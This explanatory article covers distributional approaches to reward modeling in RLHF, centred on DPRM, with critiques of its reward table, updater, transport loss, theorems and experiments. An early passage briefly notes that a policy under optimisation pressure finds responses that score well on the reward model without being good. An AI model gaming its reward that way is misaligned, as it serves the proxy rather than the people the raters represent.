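# Distributional Preference Reward Modeling: Training Language Models on a Crowd's Range of Judgements

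## How reward models handled disagreement before DPRM

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed Distributional Preference Reward Modeling (DPRM) in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* as a way to train a language model on the judgements of a whole crowd. DPRM's reward model predicts what share of the crowd would put a response in each of six quality categories, then averages the categories' scores, weighted by those shares, to get the single number used in training.

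The rest of the training is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. RLHF has to turn many people's judgements into one score per answer, and the usual method loses information about who disagreed and how strongly.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its standard form. The team, at OpenAI, used it to train a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters (papers often say "annotators" or "labelers"). The raters wrote example answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, so four ranked responses gave six comparisons. They used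 these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and a response. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, generated responses, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

That last step needs a brake. A reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy under enough pressure will find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty:

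average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT, and by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training. Much of the reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Reward models fitted to preferences are still used, for instance in the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training.

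To get from pairs to scores, developers need a rule that links the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the data:

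loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Each record in that data holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, but not the rater's identity. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. If d is A's reward minus B's, the total loss is −7 log σ(d) − 3 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, or d ≈ 0.85. The result would be the same whether all ten raters leaned slightly towards A and wavered, or seven firmly wanted A and three firmly wanted B. In effect, the formula treats the three votes for B as mistakes.

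Such disagreement is common. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting a model, which discards the size of the split.

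Some evidence suggested that this did little harm. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The difference was small, but all the raters came from one pool of contractors who had passed the same screening test. The team acknowledged this, describing its model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group of people.

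### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (December 2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out how Bradley-Terry training handles disagreement. Their central concept is hidden context: anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but the instructions a rater followed also count if the developer pools data collected under different instructions. A reward model without access to this context must merge all the contexts into one score, and the researchers asked what rule it follows in doing so.

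The rule turns out to be a voting method named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against the candidate responses:

BC(a) = average over all b of P(a preferred to b)

The theorem is that Bradley-Terry training scores response a above response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give each response any score. The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over its opponents, equals the response's win rate in the data (leaving aside a small regularisation term). The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

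Halpern and colleagues trace this mathematics back to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF. They also note that an actual reward model uses the same parameters for every response, so it cannot set each score independently and may not achieve even the result the theorem describes. With linear reward models, there are cases in which every rater prefers A to B and the fitted model still scores B higher.

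Aiming at the Borda count can lead a model to give answers that leave users worse off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or use the space for something else. Suppose, in invented units, that 80% of the users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, because the information is useless to them, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, but 80% of users choose the answer without it in a comparison. Bradley-Terry training therefore scores that answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points, and the policy learns to leave the grant out.

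The fitted scores do not depend on how much the minority gains, because the comparisons are the same whatever the size of the gain. If the grant information were worth only 2 units to a low-income student, the average would be −0.4 and the majority would be right. If it were worth 100 units, the average would be +19.2.

Bradley-Terry training does not always follow the majority. In one of the paper's constructions, response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, response b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. Response a has the highest average benefit, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and it beats each rival with 60% of the vote. Yet b wins the Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57, because it beats c by 90% to 10%. The presence of c, which hardly anyone wants, therefore decides between a and b. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring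 breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and the classic complaint about Borda's method is that it rewards blandness.

Two points soften the criticism. First, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training does rank responses by average benefit if opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every response, and independently between responses. The problem arises when some answers divide people more than others, as the grant answer does. Second, average benefit is itself a debatable target. The same researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

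### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no formula can always identify the response with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone. Their proof needs only two responses, A and B, and two imaginary populations. In both populations, A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly when they compare A with B, so they produce the same data, and any fixed procedure must give both the same ranking and be wrong about one of them. If people had instead reported their benefit as a number, ordinary least-squares regression would have converged on the average. DPRM takes a similar approach by having raters put each response in a category.

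This argument assumes that people always choose what benefits them more. People who choose inconsistently reveal a little about how much they care. If each student chose at Bradley-Terry rates based on their own benefits, the high-income students would pick the grant answer 27% of the time, because they barely mind it, and the low-income students would pick it almost always. The grant answer's share would rise from 20% to about 42%, so it would still lose.

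In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) bound how much average benefit this can lose. Let s measure how strongly people's choices depend on how much each option benefits them. If each person gives one comparison, then for any training method there is some population where the best policy would give at least s/2 times the average benefit of the trained one. For RLHF, this factor is at least about s when s is large, and adding the KL penalty can make it grow exponentially with s. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less.

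Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that the ranking by average benefit can be recovered when the same person judges the same pair several times. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages. Their proof treats every repeat as an independent draw, which is a strong assumption because people can remember their earlier answers. Data is also rarely collected this way. They note that an early dataset from the public leaderboard LM Arena held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

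### Predicting a spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which still trains the reward model on comparisons but has it predict a range of possible scores with their probabilities instead of a single score. The spread of those scores represents hidden context, and it should remain however much data the developer collects. DPRM's reward model is also distributional.

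The method has two forms. In the mean-and-variance form, each response gets a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In the categorical form, the model spreads probability over evenly spaced scores, ten of them in the experiments. The probability that a beats b is then the chance that a score drawn from a's distribution exceeds one drawn from b's, with ties counting half. Both forms train on the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the rater made. The two draws are independent, although in life one person judges both responses. And since the data still consists of comparisons, the impossibility proof applies here too: the method can flag a response as divisive, but it cannot in general recover the true average.

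The authors tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Bai and colleagues had collected. Some of its comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and others record which was less harmful, but the reward model's input does not include which standard applied. In the original data, the standard could often be inferred from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The authors therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

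The distributional models also allowed risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by their 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. Suppose a safe refusal has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and a harmful but useful answer has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Risk-averse scoring ranks the refusal first because its 0.01 quantile is about −1.2, compared with −3.7 for the harmful answer, even though the harmful answer has the higher mean.

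| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

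Risk-averse scoring cut the rate at which the categorical model scored the harmful response higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged at 66.2%. The fairer comparison is with the standard model, which a developer would otherwise have used. Its harmful-response rate was 25.1% and its helpfulness accuracy was 68.2%. Compared with that model, the rate fell by a little under half, or about 22 of the 187 pairs, while accuracy fell by two points. When responses were ranked by average score, the categorical model did worse than the standard one on both measures, so all of the gain came from using the low end of the distribution.

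The authors also computed the share of the variation in scores that differences between responses explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture, so the lower value on the mixture did indicate hidden context. But a developer would need an unmixed dataset for comparison, because the categorical model's share was 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone.

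These results are dated, since they come from a small 2023 model facing that year's jailbreaks. The authors tested reward models but did not train a policy against them. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 supplied half the labels. It remained unclear how well the method would capture a population of people with different values.

### The case for pluralism

Until this point, the debate had been about how to find the right single score. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (February 2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues questioned whether models should be fitted to one average preference at all. Some of their reasons are practical. Users want to customise their systems, and developers lose useful information when they treat human variation as noise. Other reasons are political. Many societies value the acceptance of competing values for its own sake, and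 exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. They distinguished three things that a pluralistic model might do.

- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism**: the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user or developer specifies one.
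- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If 60% of a country would answer yes to a question and 40% no, an Overton-pluralistic model presents both positions in its response. A steerable model answers from a requested perspective, such as a libertarian's. A distributionally pluralistic model, sampled a hundred times, answers yes about sixty times. The Overton approach requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision gives false balance. Steering by broad group labels risks stereotyping. Matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

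Sorensen and colleagues also suspected that alignment training was reducing distributional pluralism. They compared models before and after such training with human answers to survey questions, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On questions put to Americans, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. The only exception to this pattern was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and they could not establish what training its two versions had received. Some of the trained models had only learned to imitate example answers, without a reward model, so RLHF cannot explain all of the increases.

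## How DPRM turns many judgements into one reward

Li and colleagues designed DPRM to address two problems they see with preference datasets. First, a dataset usually attaches only one rater's view to each record, and a small group of raters may not represent a population. They therefore store a preference distribution for every response, which gives the share of raters who chose each of the six categories. Second, preferences change, so ratings that were accurate when collected can go out of date. They therefore add a rule that revises those shares when new ratings arrive.

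The researchers changed their mathematical description of the crowd during 2024. The February versions used a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about one proportion between 0 and 1 and so fits a question with two answers better than a choice among six. In May they replaced it with a categorical distribution, a list of six shares that add up to 1. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* then appeared at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the abstract, they call the revision rule a "Bayesian updater".

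### Six categories and their rewards

A rater judges whether a response is helpful, "neutral helpful" (it has the necessary information but may add little of value) or not helpful, and whether it is harmless or harmful. Each combination has a fixed reward. The last column of this table shows how ten invented raters might judge one response.

| Category | Judgement | Reward | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
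| 1 | Helpful, harmless | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Not helpful, harmless | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Helpful, harmful | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Not helpful, harmful | −3 | 1 |

The ten rewards add up to 6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−3) = 4.5, so the expected reward, which is their average, is 0.45.

It is unclear where these rewards came from. The paper says an appendix derives them, but the appendix only defines the labels. The rewards are also inconsistent with the paper's scores for single judgements. "Harmful" scores −3, yet in the combined table a move from harmless to harmful always lowers the reward by 2. A drop of 3 would have made the last three rewards −2, −2.5 and −4, and the ten raters' average 0.35. It would also have broken a tie that matters for safety, since the published table gives −1 both to a useless but harmless response,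 such as a bare refusal, and to a helpful but harmful one.

The definitions also overlap and leave a gap. A response is harmful if it gives incorrect or misleading information that could have bad consequences, but incorrect information is also a reason to call a response "not helpful". A plain factual error can therefore meet both definitions and fall in category 6. Accurate instructions for something dangerous have no obvious category, because they are not incorrect or misleading.

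### What a label is worth

Raters label each response separately and every label has a number, so anyone can average the labels, which comparisons alone do not generally allow. Averaging them means assuming that a label is worth the same whoever gives it.

The college-admissions chatbot illustrates both the gain and the price. Suppose the 80% of students from high-income families rate an answer that mentions the Pell Grant "neutral helpful" and an answer without it "helpful". The other 20% rate the first answer "helpful" and the second "not helpful", and everyone finds both harmless. The expected rewards are

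- with the grant: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6
- without the grant: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Bradley-Terry training would have favoured the answer without the grant, so a tie is an improvement for the minority. But in the original example a low-income student gained ten times what a high-income student lost. Here the gain is only four times the loss (2 points against 0.5), because each category is worth a fixed number of points. If the grant were worth a hundred times as much to the low-income students, they would still choose the same labels.

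People also use rating scales differently, so two people may give the same response different scores without disagreeing about its quality. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of people's ratings of language models, describes this as a known problem of subjective measurement. Language models that stand in for people can also use a scale differently from the people they represent. In one experiment reported in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), people's ratings fell mostly between 45 and 90 on a 100-point scale, while the models' fell mostly between 70 and 85.

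How much this matters depends on the kind of difference. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a model judge ranked responses about as consistently as a human rater did but gave lower scores, averaging 1.7 on one set where the human averaged 2.1. A constant offset like that cancels out when the same judge rates every response, but a difference in range does not. A rater who uses only categories 1 and 2 can move a response's total by half a point, whereas one who uses the whole scale can move it by four points and so has eight times the influence on the ranking. The distortion may be small in practice, since raw and normalised scores ranked the language models identically in PRISM. However, those rankings used averages over many conversations, and DPRM needs a score for each response.

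Separate ratings may also be less reliable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings by scoring them one at a time and by comparing pairs. Agreement was higher for the comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic criterion, and the advantage tended to be larger for vaguer criteria. "Neutral helpful" is a fairly vague criterion. Separate ratings give DPRM information about how strong a preference is, but they are probably less consistent than comparisons would be.

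### Adding new opinions

Suppose an eleventh rater judges the response in the table and chooses category 6. The total falls from 4.5 to 1.5, and the expected reward falls from 0.45 to 1.5 / 11 = 0.136. The most common label is still "helpful, harmless", so a developer who kept only that label would see no change.

The "Bayesian updater" performs this calculation on the shares. If a distribution rests on n ratings and a new rater chooses category k, then

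new share of k = (n × old share of k + 1) / (n + 1)

and every other share shrinks by the factor n / (n + 1). This is a running average. The name is defensible, because a standard Bayesian model of six unknown shares leads to the same formula, with n as the weight of the initial belief. That initial belief need not come from actual ratings, and Li and colleagues start from a language model's estimate of the shares.

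A running average suits a growing crowd, but it is much less suited to their second complaint, that people change their minds. Suppose the new vote for category 6 comes from one of the six raters who originally chose category 1. The crowd still has ten members, but five now choose category 1, three category 2 and two category 6, so the correct average is 0.05. The updater as written gives 0.136 because it adds the new opinion without removing the old one. If all ten raters switched to category 6, the correct score would be −3, but the updater would give −1.275, halfway between the old average and the new.

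One alternative is to give older data less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, weight each comparison by γ raised to the power of its age, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a comparison ten time steps older than the newest counts about 35% as much. In simulations, their method outperformed training that ignored the dates when preferences drifted, and did about as well when preferences stayed the same. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, but a developer could apply the same weights to DPRM's labels. The resulting estimates would be less precise. If one label arrived per time step, the weights at γ = 0.9 would never add up to more than ten labels' worth, which is too few to learn much about a small minority.

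Either way, the updater changes only the dataset. The developer still has to retrain the reward model and then the policy before a shift in opinion affects the chatbot.

Before training, Li and colleagues also adjust the labels for responses on which the raters are unanimous. They change [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] to something like [0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0] so that the reward model does not become overconfident. They move the small amount only to the next most likely category, whereas ordinary label smoothing spreads it over all six, half of which are harmful. They prove that their version distorts the label less. In this example, the adjustment changes the reward by 0.0005.

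### The optimal transport loss

DPRM's reward model has an extra layer that outputs six shares. Training it requires a measure of how wrong a predicted distribution is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ (true share of i) × log(predicted share of i)

Li and colleagues object that this ignores how far apart the categories are. In their example, 90% of people choose category 1 and 10% choose category 2, so the target is [0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. One prediction puts the 10% in category 3, "not helpful, harmless", and another puts it in category 6, "not helpful, harmful". The second error is plainly worse, but cross-entropy is the same for both. (Strictly, it is infinite for both, because each prediction gives category 2 a share of zero. If each left 1% there, both losses would be about 0.56.)

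The optimal transport loss treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks how cheaply one can be reshaped into the other. A transport plan lists the amount T(i, j) to move from category i to category j. The amounts leaving each category must add up to its predicted share, and the amounts arriving must add up to its true share. The loss is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

loss = minimum over plans of Σ T(i, j) × |reward(i) − reward(j)|

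In the example, moving 0.1 from category 3 to category 2 adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to the transport distance, while moving the same amount from category 6 adds 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

The idea came from image recognition. In *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016) made the same complaint about cross-entropy. Their example was guessing a person's age group, where mistaking an adult for a baby should be penalized more than mistaking an adult for a teenager. They also avoided the search over plans by comparing cumulative shares, which is possible when the categories lie on a line. For DPRM, this means taking the share of raters at or below each level of reward, finding the gap between the predicted and true shares, and multiplying it by the distance to the next level.

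The transport loss also suits DPRM because it limits the error in the expected reward. Moving a share s a distance d along the reward scale changes the average by exactly s × d, so the error can never exceed the loss. This is a special case of a duality theorem set out in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017). Suppose the reward model's prediction leaves out the lone critic in the ten-rater example, putting 60% in category 1 and 40% in category 2. The loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, and the predicted reward is 0.8 instead of 0.45, which is also an error of 0.35.

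The paper's lemma overstates the case against cross-entropy by claiming that moving a small share out of one category gives the same cross-entropy whichever category receives it. That is true only if the two receiving categories have equal shares in the target, as categories 3 and 6 do in the paper's example, where both have zero. For the ten-rater target, [0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.1], moving 0.1 out of category 1 gives a cross-entropy of 0.921 if the share goes to category 2 and 0.938 if it goes to category 6. Cross-entropy correctly penalizes the move to category 6 more, but the difference is slight, while the transport costs are 0.05 and 0.4.

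Cross-entropy is the better measure for one pair of categories. Categories 3 and 4 both have a reward of −1, so moving a share between them adds nothing to the transport loss. If every rater found a response helpful but harmful, and the model predicted that every rater would find it useless but harmless, the transport loss would be zero and the expected reward would be correct. But a developer could not rely on the prediction for the share of people who consider a response harmful, which they might need in order to block responses above some limit.

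Bellemare and colleagues found a less obvious weakness. When a model learns from small samples of a population, minimising the transport loss does not in general recover the population's true distribution, and it can favour predictions that are too certain. Suppose 5% of people would put a certain kind of response in category 6 and the rest would put it in category 1, so the true expected reward is 0.8. The model trains on many similar responses, each labelled by ten randomly chosen people. About 60% of the time, none of the ten chooses category 6. The prediction with the lowest average transport loss is the median of the observed category 6 shares, which is zero, so the model learns to predict a reward of 1. It would also predict zero for any such minority smaller than about 6.7% of the population. With cross-entropy, the best prediction is the mean share, which is the correct 5%.

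DPRM uses the unsquared differences between cumulative shares, although squaring them fixes the problem. Hou and colleagues had already squared them to speed up training. When Bellemare and colleagues trained models to predict the year of a song's release, the squared version gave the smallest errors and the unsquared version did significantly worse. A fixed panel of raters, such as the personas that Li and colleagues had a language model play, removes chance from the choice of raters. But the same panel can give similar responses different labels, in which case the loss still pulls predictions towards the median.

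### From a distribution to a training signal

Once trained, the reward model predicts six shares for each response that the policy writes, and a weighted sum turns them into the expected reward:

r(x, y) = Σ (predicted share of i) × reward(i)

where x is the prompt and y the response. The policy then trains in the usual way, to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus the KL penalty.

From this point on, the policy's training includes no information about how the raters disagreed. The ten-rater response scores 0.45, and so does a response that 29 of 30 raters call "neutral helpful, harmless" and one calls "not helpful, harmless", even though none of those 30 raters judged it harmful.

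A simpler model could have learned the average category score directly, and with unlimited data it would have produced the same rewards. But predicting the full distribution may give better estimates of the average. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained a network to predict how people would distribute their ratings of a photograph over a ten-point scale, and found that this also made its predictions of the mean more accurate. Their main dataset had about 200 ratings per photo, far more than most preference datasets have per response. They also kept the spread of the predicted ratings as a second output, since photos that divide opinion tend to be unconventional. DPRM could compute the spread from its predictions too, but it passes only the mean to the policy.

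### The theorem and the majority

Li and colleagues offer a theorem in support of this step. They compare each response with an ideal one that every rater puts in category 1, and prove that a response has a higher expected reward exactly when its distribution is closer to the ideal. The proof is short. To reach the ideal, every share must move to category 1, and a share in category i travels a distance of 1 − reward(i). The total cost is therefore

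Σ (share of i) × (1 − reward(i)) = 1 − expected reward

For the ten raters it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.55, which is 1 − 0.45. The theorem is correct, but it restates the definition of the expected reward, so it gives no independent reason to think the average is what a crowd wants.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. The paper states it for a family of distances, W_p. Under the standard definition, which the paper gives in an appendix, each share moved is multiplied by the pth power of the distance it moves. The result fails when p = 2. The ten-rater response then has a squared distance of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.675 from the ideal. A response that nine raters put in category 2 and one in category 3 has a squared distance of only 0.625, so it is closer to the ideal even though its expected reward is lower, at 0.35.

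According to a stronger companion proposition, DPRM gives the higher reward to whichever of two responses a larger percentage of the population favours. This is false on the ordinary reading of "favours". Suppose 60% of raters put response A in category 1 and 40% put it in category 3, while everyone puts response B in category 2. A scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and B scores 0.5, even though 60% of raters prefer A. The proof avoids this case by taking "more widely accepted" to mean closer to the ideal distribution, which assumes the conclusion.

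Any system that picks the candidate with the highest average score can overrule a majority in this way. Many people would think that right here, since B is acceptable to everyone and A fails 40% of people. But setting the values in DPRM's reward table means choosing whose preferences should prevail. If "not helpful, harmless" were worth 0 instead of −1, A would score 0.6 and win.

DPRM can give two responses the same reward even when every rater prefers one of them. Li and colleagues argue that DPRM reduces to an ordinary reward model when all raters rank responses in the same order. If every rater gives A at least as good a label as B, A's true expected reward is at least as high as B's. But with only six categories, every rater might prefer A to B and still label both "helpful, harmless". Both would then score 1, whereas a comparison would have recorded the preference.

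## The 2024 experiments and what they can show

To test DPRM, Li and colleagues had a commercial language model (they give Claude and GPT-4 as examples) rate the training responses. They explain that ratings from a large and varied group of people would have cost too much. A commercial model also judged most of the results.

### The simulated crowd

The responses came from the Anthropic data that Bai and colleagues collected. Li and colleagues took 8,000 pairs from the helpfulness part and 4,000 from the harmlessness part. The chosen and rejected responses in each pair were rated separately, so the 12,000 pairs gave 24,000 training examples.

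The model first estimated how a diverse public would divide among the six categories. It then picked one category as each of seven personas, and the Bayesian updater added these picks to the estimate. Six of the personas were characters: a strict scientist (60), a friendly kindergarten teacher (25), an aggressive politician (40), an impulsive teenager (18), a responsible chief executive (50) and an eccentric artist (35). The seventh was "Helpful Assistant", with no age, education or temperament specified.

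The personas' influence on the final distribution depends on how many ratings the initial guess counted as, which Li and colleagues do not report. The personas supplied 7/8 of the distribution if the guess counted as one rating, but 7/107, or about 7%, if it counted as a hundred.

The prompt for the rejected response included the shares already guessed for the chosen one. It also stated that people had found the rejected response less helpful (or less harmless), so the model should expect a worse result. That tied the simulated crowd to one rater's choice, although DPRM was meant to avoid relying on single raters. The personas received no such hint and could disagree with the original label. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to play horseshoes. A model answering as a machine-learning engineer preferred the rejected response because it was concise, even though it wrongly describes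 horseshoes as discs. The model preferred the chosen response for its detail when answering as a strict scientist.

### Five systems

The reward models were 1.3-billion-parameter versions of OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. The policies were two larger OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. All of them are far weaker than the models of 2026, so their scores are now useful only for comparing the training methods.

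For each policy, Li and colleagues compared five systems. One had no reinforcement learning, one was trained against a Bradley-Terry reward model, and three were trained against three versions of DPRM, which used cross-entropy, "Wasserstein" and optimal transport losses respectively.

Li and colleagues do not make clear how their Wasserstein loss differs from their optimal transport loss. Wasserstein distances are the W_p family from the paper's theorem, and the two losses are identical when p = 1 and both use the same reward table. The paper does not give the value of p or the distances used in the Wasserstein loss. It also describes a smoothed form of optimal transport that is faster to compute, but does not say whether the experiments used it.

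### DPRM's own scores

In the first test, each policy answered new prompts and DPRM predicted how the crowd would rate the answers. The table shows the predicted percentage in the best category, "helpful, harmless", with the published spread. The expected rewards are not in the paper but can be calculated from its average shares and reward table.

| System | OPT-2.7B: best category | Expected reward | OPT-6.7B: best category | Expected reward | Llama 2: best category | Expected reward |
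|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 23.5 ± 11.0 | 0.26 | 26.5 ± 13.2 | 0.32 | 33.2 ± 16.2 | 0.58 |
| Bradley-Terry | 24.2 ± 11.4 | 0.24 | 24.7 ± 11.0 | 0.30 | 33.9 ± 16.1 | 0.59 |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 28.7 ± 11.8 | 0.43 | 27.9 ± 11.8 | 0.39 | 36.0 ± 15.7 | 0.55 |
| DPRM, Wasserstein | 28.0 ± 11.5 | 0.40 | 26.3 ± 12.1 | 0.34 | 33.2 ± 14.4 | 0.58 |
| DPRM, optimal transport | 30.0 ± 11.6 | 0.41 | 28.3 ± 13.0 | 0.41 | 37.6 ± 15.2 | 0.62 |

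The optimal transport version has the largest share of output in the best category on all three policies. Its expected reward is the highest on OPT-6.7B and Llama 2, but the cross-entropy version is slightly ahead on OPT-2.7B because the optimal transport version puts less of its output in "not helpful, harmless" (7.9% against 9.6%). On Llama 2, the cross-entropy version scores below both Bradley-Terry and the policy without reinforcement learning, although Li and colleagues write that all three DPRM versions consistently improve on Bradley-Terry.

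The spreads are much larger than the differences between systems, but the differences could still be meaningful. If the spreads are standard deviations across responses, a spread of 15 points over 500 prompts would leave the average uncertain by only about 0.7 points. But at least one published spread cannot be such a standard deviation. The share of the optimal transport version's Llama 2 output in the worst category, "not helpful, harmful", is 0.15% ± 4.03, and a quantity between 0 and 100% that averages 0.15% cannot have a standard deviation above about 3.9. The safety gain is also fragile. Bradley-Terry's share in that category is 0.33%, and with 500 prompts a single very bad response could account for the difference.

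A more serious problem is that DPRM scored policies trained to score well with DPRM, while the Bradley-Terry policy was trained for a different target. A high score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that anyone would prefer the answers. The second test gives a reason to doubt that DPRM's scores reflect preferences. On OPT-2.7B, DPRM ranked the Bradley-Terry policy below the model with no reinforcement learning, but the simulated judges in the second test ranked the Bradley-Terry response first more often (20 to 24% of the time, compared with 9 to 13%).

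### First places among five systems

In that second test, a commercial model played the seven personas again and ranked the five systems' responses to each prompt. Li and colleagues report how often each system came first, which would be 20% of the time by chance.

On prompts from the same source as the training data, the optimal transport version took the most first places in 20 of the 21 combinations of persona and policy, with shares of up to 33.5%. In the other, the Wasserstein version led by a single vote. Li and colleagues describe a test set of 1,000 samples, but shares such as 11.62% and 7.82% are impossible with 1,000 votes and match 58 and 39 out of 499. With about 500 votes, each share has a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

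They also tested the Llama 2 policies on prompts from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, this time with human judges as well.

| System | First places, human judges | First places, simulated judges (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 12.7–16.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | 17.0% | 17.8–25.5% |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 17.8% | 10.8–20.4% |
| DPRM, Wasserstein | 21.9% | 15.2–22.1% |
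| DPRM, optimal transport | 29.7% | 24.6–31.3% |

The human votes are the best evidence in the paper, because neither DPRM nor the personas produced them. People chose the optimal transport version 29.7% of the time and Bradley-Terry 17.0%. The strength of this result depends on how many people judged and how many votes they cast, which Li and colleagues do not report. With 100 independent votes, the lead would be just under two standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce, but with 500 it would be more than four.

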